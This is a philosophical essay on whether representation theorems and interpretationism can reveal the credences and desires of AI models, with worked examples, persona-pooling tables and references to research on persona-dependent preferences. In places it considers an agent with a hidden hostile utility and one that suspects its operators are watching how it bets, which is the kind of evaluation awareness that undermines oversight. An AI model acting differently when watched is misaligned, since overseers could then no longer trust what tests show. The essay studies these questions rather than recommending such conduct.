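Elliott writes about people, but his argument also raises a problem for tests of language models. A researcher who asks a model to choose between A and B changes only the text it reads, and this text is evidence. The model can still refuse, ask a question or write a poem, so its options stay the same. If this is right, an experiment that seems to show how a model chooses when its options change actually shows how it behaves when its evidence changes.

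The offer may even change the credence the researcher is trying to measure. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) point out that betting rates and credences can differ for this reason. Suppose a model at work on a long task has credence 0.05 that someone has planted an error in its instructions. A researcher offers it 100 credits if there is a planted error. The model takes the offer as a hint, and its credence rises to 0.3. The researcher then correctly measures a credence of 0.3, but the model's credence was 0.05 before she made the offer.

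Asking each question in a fresh context does not prevent this, because each offer can still affect its own answer. The researcher could reduce the problem by describing the same events and prizes in every prompt and varying only which prize goes with which event. The prompts would then differ so little that the answers should reflect roughly one set of beliefs. But these would be the beliefs of a model that has read the description, and the researcher would need some other reason to think the model has the same beliefs when it is at work.

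### Beliefs that do not behave like probabilities

Savage's proof that only one credence function fits an agent's preference ranking assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda 2000) shows that the same ranking also fits a belief function that breaks the laws of probability, combined with a different decision rule. Even an observer who knew the entire ranking could not tell from it alone which of the two functions describes the agent's beliefs.

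His example replaces each credence with a number between 1 and 10:

strength of belief in E = 9 × credence in E + 1.

To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies the strength of its belief in each event by the utility of the outcome there, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results. The AI agent in Ramsey's experiment had credence 0.25 in rain, so its strength of belief is 3.25 in rain and 7.75 in dry weather. Grant A had utility 1, grant C had utility 0 and grant D had utility 0.25. The gamble "A if it rains, otherwise C" is now worth

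(3.25 × 1 − 1) + (7.75 × 0 − 0) = 2.25.

Grant D for certain is worth 10 × 0.25 − 0.25, which is also 2.25, so the agent is indifferent between them, just as before. The new rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so it never changes a choice. But the strengths of belief in rain and in dry weather add up to 11, while the agent's belief that one or the other will happen has a strength of 10. These strengths therefore aren't probabilities, because the probabilities of two events that exclude each other must add up to the probability that one or the other happens.

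The best response is that Zynda has written the same beliefs in another notation. Elliott defends this response in a recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, by comparing credence with length. A 1-metre rod and a 2-metre rod laid end to end measure 3 metres. Someone could instead record lengths as powers of ten, so that the rods measure 10 and 100 and together measure 1,000. She would have to multiply where others add, and rewrite any law of physics that involves length, but she would be describing the same rods.

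Elliott proposes a test for whether two decision theories differ only in notation. It must be possible to translate every credence function and every utility function separately, number by number, so that each pair leads to the same preferences after translation. Zynda's belief function passes this test. Zynda suggested that if such different functions represent the same beliefs, then perhaps only their order is real. The agent would find rain less likely than dry weather, but there would be no fact about how much less. Elliott rejects this because length can also be measured on the power-of-ten scale, and it is still meaningful to say that one rod is twice as long as another.

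Some rival interpretations fail Elliott's test, and these are more worrying. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in rain and about 0.87 in dry weather, so that it overestimates both. Suppose it is also cautious and squares each credence before using it to weigh a prize, which gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If its other credences are inflated in the same way, the agent will make the same choices as one that has credences of 0.25 and 0.75 and no special caution. On the usual understanding of such theories, one agent is overconfident and the other is not, and a researcher could not tell them apart by offering more bets. Utilities that vary with the state produce another rival of this kind.

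### Being representable and having beliefs

Zynda argues more broadly that being representable as having certain credences is different from having them. In Meacham and Weisberg's story, Sherlock Holmes can be represented as having credences that he has lost. Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk has beliefs that her preferences do not reveal.

One could try to bridge this gap by claiming that the credences and utilities in the theorem happen to match the agent's real ones, or that they match by definition. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism*, a preprint of their 2011 paper, that neither claim is adequate.

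The claim that an agent's actual beliefs and values match the ones the theorem assigns is psychological, and for people the evidence is against it. Many shoppers will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to save the same $10 on a computer that costs over $2,000. Psychologists have theories that predict such choices better than expected utility theory does. A defender can instead claim only that the theorem describes the beliefs of any agent that does satisfy its axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has studied such an agent, and that an agent could satisfy the axioms in many ways without having those beliefs. They compare the claim to saying that a perfect utilitarian would have no bodily desires, which there is no evidence for or against.

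AI may eventually provide agents whose choices are almost perfectly consistent. A developer could follow Andrews's suggestion and train a model to choose consistently. But such training would reward consistent choices however the model made them, so its success would not show that the model chose by weighing credences and utilities.

The alternative is to define an agent's credences as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. No experiment could then refute the claim that these are its credences, but it is unclear why anyone should care about them. Beliefs in the ordinary sense affect memory, perception and emotion as well as choice, and people sometimes act against them. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. A researcher who asks whether a model believes it is being tested presumably wants to know about something that could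 affect its reasoning and its answers to other questions, as well as its bets. Another drawback is that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms would have no credences at all.

### Three ways to fail, and three replies

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, ask whether an ideal interpreter could use a representation theorem to work out an agent's beliefs and desires from the physical facts alone. They argue that every existing theorem fails in at least one of these ways:

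- *Underdetermination*: incompatible credence functions fit the agent's preferences.
- *Inapplicability*: the axioms are so demanding that no real agent comes close to satisfying them.
- *Inaccessibility*: the theorem requires facts about the agent that the interpreter cannot get from its behaviour.

Avoiding one of these failures tends to lead to another. Jeffrey's axioms are relatively modest, but they can leave open even which of two events the agent thinks more likely. Savage gets a single credence function by demanding much more of the agent, including preferences about acts that could not exist. Bradley stays closer to Jeffrey and adds preferences between conditionals. For example, a diner might prefer to learn "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" rather than "if it's beef, there will be beer". Her choice of dinner can show that she prefers chicken with white wine to beef with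 beer, but it can't reveal her preference between the two conditionals. The decision theorist James Joyce adds judgements about which of two events is more likely, but these are beliefs, which the interpreter was trying to discover.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the prospects for a successful theorem are bleak, but they do not claim to have ruled out a future one. However, their standard is very high because they are testing the view that physical facts fix every belief and desire. A researcher who only wants to measure some of an AI system's beliefs can answer each objection differently.

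A researcher can answer the objection that her method doesn't apply by limiting what she measures. A method of measurement doesn't have to work for every agent or every event, whereas if satisfying the axioms is part of having beliefs, every agent with beliefs has to satisfy them at least roughly. Gaifman and Liu's version of Savage's theorem needs only two prizes, each of which is possible in every state and has the same value in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that no act could have the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. So the researcher can't use such prizes to measure an agent's credence in a meteorite strike, but she can still use them to measure its credence in rain, given that no meteorite strikes.

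Inaccessibility is less of a problem for someone who shares a language with the agent. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's interpreter is not allowed to assume any facts about meaning, but a researcher who tests a language model in English has no reason to accept this restriction. She can ask the model which of the two conditionals about dinner it would rather learn.

Davidson tried to avoid assuming shared meanings. His interpreter observes which sentences an agent would prefer to be true and uses the pattern to identify the agent's expression for "not both". The interpreter can then use that expression to work out "and", "or" and "not". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson answer that this method cannot identify the kind of "if" that Bradley needs, because the truth of such a conditional does not depend only on whether its parts are true. Using language is therefore the better reply, but it assumes shared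 meanings, so anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that choices alone are enough.

Underdetermination is the hardest of the three to answer. Davidson compared the differences between equally good interpretations to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison suits Zynda's belief function, but not interpretations that differ on which of two events an agent thinks more likely. A more promising reply is that researchers seldom need to identify the correct interpretation. If one of the interpretations that fit a model's choices is correct, and all of them give the model a credence above 0.1 in some event, a researcher can conclude that its credence is above 0.1 without knowing which one is correct.

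This reply fails for the medical agent, because its behaviour fits some interpretations on which it wants its report to help someone and others on which it doesn't. Lewis thought that an interpreter should choose between such interpretations by asking which beliefs and desires would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. An interpreter who applied that test would presumably reject the hostile interpretation, even though it fits everything the agent would ever do.

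## The view that standards of reasonableness select the right interpretation

Lewis's test is a *principle of charity*, a rule that interpreters should prefer whichever beliefs and desires make the agent most reasonable. Interpretationists rely on such rules to address the problem of underdetermination.

### Lewis, Davidson and Dennett

Lewis, Davidson and Dennett disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use. David Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis lets the interpreter use all the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted, to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. On Lewis's view, the interpreter should credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place.

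Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour, including speech, as evidence. He assumes that most of what a speaker believes is true and consistent, and uses this assumption to work out what the speaker means. If a stranger keeps saying the same unfamiliar sentence when it starts to rain, the interpreter supposes that she has noticed the rain and is talking about it.

Dennett is more interested in prediction. His observer asks what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his remark that an agent whose behavior this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

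Suppose two AI systems behave identically in every situation but work differently inside. Davidson's and Dennett's methods both give them the same beliefs and desires. Lewis's method could distinguish them, and Chalmers points out that it is compatible with studying a system's internal mechanisms. So Lewis's version of charity does not imply that behaviour is enough to determine a system's beliefs and desires.

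### Why an interpreter needs some standard

The computer scientist Bryan Wilder argued in a 2026 blog post that nobody can interpret a language model without some standard of rationality. Without one, an interpreter can make sense of any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. A man who throws away his umbrella whenever it rains may love getting wet, or may think umbrellas attract lightning. Predictability is not enough to justify attributing beliefs, since a clock is predictable and nobody explains it by what it believes. Wilder accepts that people never fully meet standards of rationality, and that it is fair to ask why such standards should suit language models.

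The argument is convincing, but it leaves open how demanding the standard should be. A modest standard would require only that an agent choose consistently and respond properly to evidence. The example of the AI agent writing a medical report shows that this standard does little to determine which interpretation is right.

Suppose the agent has read the records of 1,000 similar reports. Nobody opened 500 of them, researchers read 450 but didn't use them, and 50 led to a new drug. A reasonable agent would expect its own report to have roughly the same chances. This rules out the hostile interpretation described earlier, on which the agent is certain that no drug will result. It also rules out the benevolent one, on which the agent thinks finishing the report gives an even chance of a drug.

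However, the records say nothing about what the agent wants. The agent's total credence in the three results is still 0.6, so the records suggest credences of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.03. Many sets of utilities fit these credences and the agent's behaviour, including the following:

| What happens after the agent finishes | Credence | Utility if it cares about patients | Utility if it is hostile | Utility if it only wants to finish |
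|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the report | 0.30 | 6 | 7.1 | 7 |
| Researchers read it but make no use of it | 0.27 | 7 | 7.1 | 7 |
| It leads to a new drug | 0.03 | 17 | 5.1 | 7 |

The average utility of finishing is 7 in each column, as before, so the agent would behave the same way. It is also equally rational in each column, if rationality only requires choosing consistently and following the evidence. To choose between the columns, the interpreter needs a standard for desires as well as beliefs.

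### Reasonable by whose lights?

Lewis's standard favours the caring interpretation, because most of us would want patients to get a new drug. But an interpreter who relies on this assumes that the agent shares ordinary human concerns, and a safety researcher may be trying to find out whether it does. The result also depends on who is interpreting, since someone who opposed the drug on moral grounds could follow the same rule and choose the hostile interpretation.

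The assumption has some independent support when applied to people. Karl has a body like ours, with similar needs, and other people brought him up. A language model has a very different history, so it would be fairer to judge an interpretation by what the model is likely to believe and want after its training.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection. On one theory, certain perceptual states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects because responding to such objects helped earlier toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps the weight settings that reduce a model's errors, which gives those settings a function. This is a promising way to work out what a model's internal states represent, but less helpful for working out what the model wants.

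Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain why in *How to Count AIs*. Developers reward some outputs and penalise others, and the model generalises from these examples to some set of values. A puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may learn not to urinate indoors, or only to avoid the living room. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs and programming problems. Arbel and colleagues think this makes models inclined to pursue goals and better at pursuing them. The medical agent's training could therefore have produced an agent that cares about patients, or one that cares only about finishing its task. Charity favours the first interpretation, but the training history gives no clear reason to prefer it.

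A model's training is also hard to use as evidence of its beliefs. A model trained on a flat-Earth forum has to learn what the members would write next, which it can do without agreeing with them. If the interpreter treated every training text as testimony that the model accepted, she would have to attribute many contradictions to it. She has to decide which texts it would be reasonable for the model to believe, and that decision depends again on her own opinions. Outside researchers also usually cannot see the training data.

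Charity works much better for beliefs that depend on the current conversation, because the transcript contains everything the model has read since its training. No interpreter has such a complete record of what a person has seen and heard. If the medical agent has read the 1,000 records and can do the arithmetic, an observer has good reason to think it expects about one report in twenty to lead to a drug.

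### What does ChatGPT want?

An interpreter could instead choose the beliefs and desires that best predict what a system does, whether or not we would share them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in this way in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman's approach favours interpretations that are accurate, powerful and tractable. That is, the beliefs and desires should correctly predict a wide range of behaviour and be simple enough to use.

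These criteria can separate some candidate desires. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email that will trick people into revealing their passwords, and it refuses. If it wanted only to follow instructions, it would have written the email. If it wanted only to predict the next word, we could not tell what it would do without already knowing which words were likely, so this desire has little predictive power. If it wanted to be helpful, honest and harmless, we could predict that it would refuse this request but help with an ordinary email. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that chatbots tend to have these three desires, which developers try to instil, and that they also tend to have whatever goals the prompt specifies.

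They regard such desires as real. In a comment on pauldfr's blog, Goldstein compares these desires to tectonic plates, whose existence depends only on whether the best geological theory includes them. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires whenever the best theory of its behaviour includes them, and not otherwise. It does not need structured representations inside it.

This makes the choice between interpretations depend less on human values, but it has an odd consequence for the medical agent. The caring, hostile and task-focused interpretations predict the same behaviour, so only simplicity can distinguish them. The simplest interpretation is that the agent wants to finish its report and doesn't care what happens next. Simplicity would favour that interpretation even if the developers had succeeded in making the agent care about patients.

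Using a model's behaviour in other conversations to interpret the agent writing the report assumes that the same agent is acting in all of them. On that assumption, if the model gave careful medical advice in thousands of other conversations, that would seem to be evidence that the agent cares about patients.

### Which thing has the beliefs?

Lewis's interpreter never had to ask where Karl begins and ends. With a language model there are several candidates, and Beckmann and Butlin compare the main ones:

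| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations. |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | A conversation may move between servers, and one server handles many conversations. |
| Virtual instance | One model's processing of one conversation, on any hardware | Its character may change partway through. |
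| Thread | A whole conversation, even if different models take turns | A new model does not inherit the old one's internal states. |
| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active | It begins with access to the memories of another mind. |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms that produce one persona in any conversation | Its separate conversations share no memories. |

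A *persona* here is a stable, recognisable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The default persona of most chatbots is a helpful assistant.

Goldstein and Lederman reject the model as a candidate because no set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well enough. In the comment, Goldstein writes that each conversation is roughly its own agent, and that it is misguided to look for one set of beliefs and desires per model. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly defends the view that users interact with virtual entities tied to conversation threads.

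Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances to threads because a conversation can switch models. In their example, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its activations represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have had the same transcript but not Claude's plan, and might have ended the line with "habit" instead.

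They also take the two persona views seriously. In some long conversations, a model gradually takes on a persona that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura. Aura's apparent beliefs and desires differ from the assistant's, and users can elicit Aura without asking for it. Goldstein and Lederman's three desires and the goals in the prompt would therefore not predict Aura's behaviour well.

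It is harder to say whether Aura is a new mind or the same mind with a new character. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, but most people would say he was still Gage. He kept his memories, and a model that becomes Aura likewise keeps access to the earlier conversation. On the other hand, an observer who wants to predict what the model will do next needs to know Aura's desires rather than the assistant's.

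The model-persona view would give an observer the most data, because every conversation with the same persona would be evidence about one mind. But suppose one user credibly tells Aura that an election has taken place, and another credibly tells it that the election has been postponed. A single mind would then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the different beliefs. An observer would still need to record which conversation each belief came from.

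The choice of candidate matters for the experiments described earlier, in which a researcher asks each question in a fresh context. If each conversation is a separate agent, a thousand answers come from a thousand agents, and each agent's single choice reveals very little about it. The researcher can reply that these agents have the same weights and nearly the same prompt, so each agent's choice shows what the others would have chosen. This reply is good if the same persona is active in every conversation.

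### How pooling personas creates incoherence

Suppose a model has two personas, an assistant and an "evil" character, and can write a story, solve a maths problem or write a scam email. The assistant ranks them in the order story, maths, scam. The evil persona ranks them scam, story, maths. Each ranking is perfectly consistent. A researcher who doesn't know about the personas offers each pair of tasks many times, and each persona happens to answer half the time:

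| Choice offered | Assistant picks | Evil persona picks | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story or maths | Story | Story | Story 100% |
| Story or scam | Story | Scam | 50% each |
| Maths or scam | Maths | Scam | 50% each |

If the researcher takes an even split to show indifference, she will conclude that the model values the story and the maths each as much as the scam. The story and the maths should then have the same utility, yet the model always chooses the story over the maths. So she would record incoherent preferences that neither persona has.

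Real personas can differ this much. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered open-weight models many pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task. The utilities of an evil persona correlated at −0.146 with those of the default assistant, so the assistant's preferences were almost no help in predicting the evil persona's choices.

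Wilder asks whether there might be an agent beneath the personas with beliefs of its own, in which case the clashes would reveal that agent's incoherence. Gilg and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts utilities from a model's activations, using only the assistant's choices. The probe also predicted the evil persona's utilities, with a correlation of 0.243. This correlation is weak, but the predictions were clearly better than assuming that the evil persona has the same utilities as the assistant. The personas seem to share part of a mechanism for valuing tasks, even though they value different things. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stay the same across personas, though they mostly studied personas they had created with prompts.

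Separating the personas removes the incoherence in the example, but an observer could attribute any two conflicting choices to different personas, and then no model would ever count as inconsistent. Goldstein and Lederman's approach guards against this by ruling out interpretations that divide a system too finely. A researcher can also decide how to group the answers before seeing them, for example by system prompt, and then check whether the groups predict new choices.

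## Does a full preference ranking fix the beliefs? Jeffrey's theory

Suppose an observer has separated an AI system's personas and knows the complete preference ranking of one of them, with no gaps or cycles. Whether this tells her what the persona believes depends on what the ranking covers. Savage's theorem gives a single credence function, but only if the agent also ranks acts that could not exist. Richard Jeffrey's theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), leaves such acts out. As a result, the same ranking can fit both an agent that thinks an event likely and an agent that thinks it unlikely.

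### Everything is a proposition

Savage treats states, outcomes and acts as different kinds of things, while Jeffrey uses only propositions, such as "it rains in Boston tomorrow". The agent has a credence and a utility for each proposition it considers possible. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I finish the report".

The utility of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true. If X can be true in two ways, X₁ and X₂, then

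U(X) = P(X₁ given X) × U(X₁) + P(X₂ given X) × U(X₂).

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies this to one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp. If a swim has utility 10 without cramp and −40 with it, and she thinks the chance of cramp is one in ten, the swim has utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. The figure of −40 is itself an average, since a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown. In this theory, the value of every proposition depends on the agent's beliefs.

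Jeffrey's theory suits an agent that can be questioned in sentences. A researcher can give a language model any two statements, including statements about the model's own acts, and ask which it would rather have true. She doesn't need constant acts, or gambles in which a coin toss controls something it couldn't affect. The theory combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", so the model can keep its beliefs about what causes what.

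However, preferring X to Y in this theory means roughly that the agent would rather learn that X is true, and its choices may not match that preference. Broome discusses a prisoner's dilemma between twins, who could equally be two copies of a model. Each copy gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 7. Suppose each copy is 90% sure that the other will make the same choice. The news that it cooperates then has utility 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and the news that it doesn't has utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But its choice doesn't affect the other copy, and it gets more by not cooperating whatever the other copy does. Most people conclude that it should not cooperate.

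A copy that reasoned this way would prefer one proposition but make the other true, so an observer who inferred its preference from its choice would get the preference backwards. Jeffrey's framework allows for such an agent. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that the framework describes beliefs and desires and can be combined with different rules for choosing. The observer therefore needs to know which rule the agent follows before she can infer its ranking from its choices.

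### The axioms

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory and explained it to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theorem requires the agent to rank every pair of propositions it considers possible, without cycles. The ranking must also be continuous, which roughly means that a proposition doesn't jump in rank when it grows or shrinks by ever smaller pieces.

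The *averaging* axiom applies to two propositions, X and Y, that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers X to Y, it must rank "X or Y" strictly between them. If it ranks them equally, it must rank "X or Y" equal to both. For example, a model that prefers running its job on a fast server to running it on a slow one should rank "fast or slow" between the two.

The *impartiality* axiom lets us tell from an agent's preferences whether it thinks two propositions are equally likely. Suppose the agent ranks X and Y equally and prefers Z to both, and no two of the three can be true together. The less likely the agent thinks X is, the higher it ranks "X or Z", because Z has more weight in the average. So if it ranks "X or Z" equal to "Y or Z", it must think X and Y are equally likely. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer for every Z that the agent doesn't rank equal to X and Y.

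Impartiality is the less natural of the two axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeffrey's comment on it: "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome notes that the explanation of the axiom assumes that utilities are averages, which is what the theorem should establish. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect.

The theorem also assumes that any possible proposition can be divided endlessly into smaller ones. Coin tosses can provide these divisions, as they did for Savage's events. But *Radical interpretation and decision theory* notes that the theorem requires more propositions than any language has sentences. A researcher who asks questions in English can therefore never obtain the whole ranking.

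### One ranking, opposite beliefs

If an agent satisfies all of this, some credence function P and utility function U fit its preferences. Usually, many others do too. Set the utility of a tautology, a proposition that is true in every world, to 0. Then the following pair fits the ranking equally well, for any number c that keeps 1 + cU(X) above zero for every X:

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cU(X))

U′(X) = U(X) / (1 + cU(X)).

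The observer can also multiply U′ by any positive number. Bolker proved that, once the tautology has utility 0, there are no other pairs.

Suppose an AI agent's research project may grow, stay the same size or shrink. The table lists every proposition that these three possibilities can form, from best to worst, and compares two interpretations of the agent. The second interpretation comes from the first by setting c = 0.5.

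| Proposition | First credence | First utility | Second credence | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project grows | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| It grows or stays the same | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| It stays the same | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| It grows or shrinks | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| It grows, stays the same or shrinks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It stays the same or shrinks | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.67 |
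| It shrinks | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |

Both interpretations give the same ranking, including the three-way tie in the middle. But under the first interpretation the agent thinks the project is twice as likely to shrink as to grow, and under the second it thinks the reverse.

This works because credence multiplied by utility is the same on both interpretations. For growth, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 × 1. On the second interpretation, the agent is more hopeful, but this is offset because it cares less about growth and more about shrinkage. This is more than a change of notation, because the new credences depend on the old utilities as well as the old credences.

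In this example c can be any number between −0.5 and 1, so the agent's credence in growth could be almost anything from 0 to 0.6. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) cites a result by C. Villegas that when propositions are endlessly divisible, two different credence functions must disagree, for at least one pair of propositions, about which is likelier.

The ranking still fixes some beliefs. The credence that the project stays the same is 0.4 for every c, because that proposition has the same utility as the tautology. This requires the complete, endlessly divisible ranking. With a ranking of only the seven propositions in the table, this credence could vary too. Impartiality also lets the observer compare the likelihoods of any two incompatible propositions that the agent ranks equally. So the observer can learn the agent's credence in matters about which it is neutral,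 such as most coin tosses. This is less useful to a safety researcher, who is more likely to ask about matters the agent cares about, such as whether its operators will shut it down.

### Why a bet does not settle the matter

It might seem that a bet would show whether the agent thinks growth or shrinkage likelier. Suppose the observer unexpectedly offers it a faster chip, and it must choose between receiving the chip only if the project grows and receiving it only if the project shrinks. On the first interpretation, the chip raises the utility of growth from 2 to 3 and the utility of shrinkage from −1 to −0.6. The two bets then have these utilities:

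- Betting on growth: 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- Betting on shrinkage: 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.16

The agent bets on growth. But "I bet on growth" is a proposition, so the formula for U′ also applies to it. On the second interpretation, the bets have utilities of about 0.18 and 0.15, and the agent still bets on growth.

The agent's bet on growth is surprising, because on the second interpretation the chip raises its utility by about 1.14 if the project shrinks but only 0.2 if it grows. Its credences in shrinkage and growth are 0.2 and 0.4, so the bet on shrinkage should add about 0.23 and the bet on growth only 0.08. The agent still bets on growth because, on this interpretation, it also treats its own bet as evidence about the project. Its credence in growth is about 0.45 if it bets on growth and 0.37 if it bets on shrinkage.

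An observer could reject the second interpretation if she knew that the agent saw no connection between its bet and the project's future. Savage's method assumes that the agent sees none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this takes for granted part of what the method should discover, since whether the agent sees a connection is a fact about its beliefs. The assumption is harmless for bets on rain in Boston but riskier for bets on what the operators will do, because an agent may suspect that they are watching how it bets.

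### Three ways to recover a single credence function

The first remedy is to consider agents whose utilities have no upper or lower limit. Suppose growth and shrinkage each include some very unlikely possibilities, so that utilities on the first interpretation run from −100 to 100, but the averages in the table stay the same. To keep 1 + cU above zero, c must now lie between −0.01 and 0.01, which puts the credence in growth between 0.196 and 0.204. If utilities have no limit in either direction, c must be 0, and the credence is exactly 0.2.

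*Radical interpretation and decision theory* objects that people probably don't have such preferences, and that an agent shouldn't need them in order to have beliefs. It also mentions the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has infinite expected utility because its prizes double in value each time their probability halves. Broome answers this last point well by noting that building the gamble means attaching chosen probabilities to prizes, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow. But Broome also observes that it is hard to say what unlimited utilities look like in a preference ranking, because even if there is always something better and something worse, the utilities might approach a limit without reaching it.

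This is the only one of the three remedies that relies solely on the ranking of ordinary propositions. No finite list of choices could show that an agent's utilities are unlimited, but judging by the figures above, a researcher probably doesn't need to show this. She can narrow the range of credences by asking about extremely good and extremely bad possibilities, if the agent's answers about them are reliable.

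Joyce's remedy is to add a second ranking, which orders propositions by how strongly the agent believes them. If the agent is more confident that its project will shrink than that it will grow, c must be below 0.25, so its credence in growth is below 0.3. Comparisons with coin tosses can narrow this further. If the agent thinks growth is less likely than two heads in a row from a fair coin but more likely than three in a row, its credence in growth is between 0.125 and 0.25. With enough comparisons of the right kind, only one credence function fits.

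Choices cannot supply this second ranking, so a researcher would have to ask the model which proposition is more likely, or look for the answer in its activations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce regards the lack of uniqueness as an advantage of Jeffrey's theory, because reasonable conditions on preference should not be enough to settle what someone believes.

Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, a remedy he first published in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (1998). Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives the value of learning "if X, then Y" as

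P(X) × (U(X and Y) − U(X)).

This separates the two interpretations of the research agent. On the first, "if the project grows, I get the chip" is worth 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2, and "if it shrinks, I get the chip" is worth 0.4 × (−0.6 + 1) = 0.16. On the second, they are worth 0.08 and about 0.23, so the agent would rather learn the conditional about shrinking. Bradley proves that preferences over a rich enough set of conditionals determine a single credence function and, once the tautology has utility 0, a utility function that is unique except for its scale. Like Ramsey's method, the proof relies on propositions about which the agent is neutral, and it doesn't assume that a prize has the same value in every state.

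Bradley acknowledges that choices reflect attitudes to conditionals only indirectly. The nearest equivalent to choosing a conditional is taking a bet like the one with the chip, which reveals the agent's preference between the conditionals only if the agent doesn't treat its own choice as evidence. Asking a language model which conditional it would rather learn helps only if the researcher knows how the model understands "if". If it takes "if the project grows, I get the chip" to mean only "the project doesn't grow, or I get the chip", the sentence expresses an ordinary proposition that Jeffrey's theory already includes, and both interpretations again fit the model's answers.

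### Credences about one's own acts

Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, includes a credence that the agent will perform a given act. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, think Savage was right to omit these credences. In their view, an agent deciding whether to do something has no credence that it will do it. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) sets out the case for this view and rejects it.

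Spohn's main argument is that such credences play no role in rational choice. Jeffrey's formula seems to support this, because the utility of finishing a report depends on what is likely if the agent finishes it, not on how likely it is to finish. Elliott replies that a credence can exist without playing a role in the choice. In Savage's theory, how much an agent would like it to rain plays no role in choosing between acts that can't affect the weather, yet people plainly have desires about the weather.

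Spohn's view also rules out many other credences. Suppose an agent thinks a server has a 0.5 chance of overloading if the agent runs a job and a 0.1 chance otherwise. If its overall credence in an overload is 0.3, its credence in running the job must be 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. So if the agent has no credence in running the job, it can't have an overall credence in an overload either. Spohn accepts this consequence.

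Elliott's best objection is about how credences change over time. He is confident today that he will choose a caffeinated drink tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. On Spohn's view, this confidence disappears while he is choosing and then comes back. The standard rule for learning from evidence cannot explain such a change. Elliott finds it more plausible that people have these credences while they deliberate but cannot access them, or should not use them, a weaker claim he takes from Wlodek Rabinowicz.

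Elliott's argument is stronger, but it makes less difference to an observer than one might expect. Both sides agree that an agent can have credences about its past and future acts, so a researcher can ask what a model expects to do tomorrow, but she usually can't derive the answer from its preferences. Jeffrey's theory allows the agent a credence in "I follow the instruction", but the formula for P′ applies to this proposition as it does to any other. Unless the agent is neutral about following the instruction, the ranking usually doesn't determine that credence.

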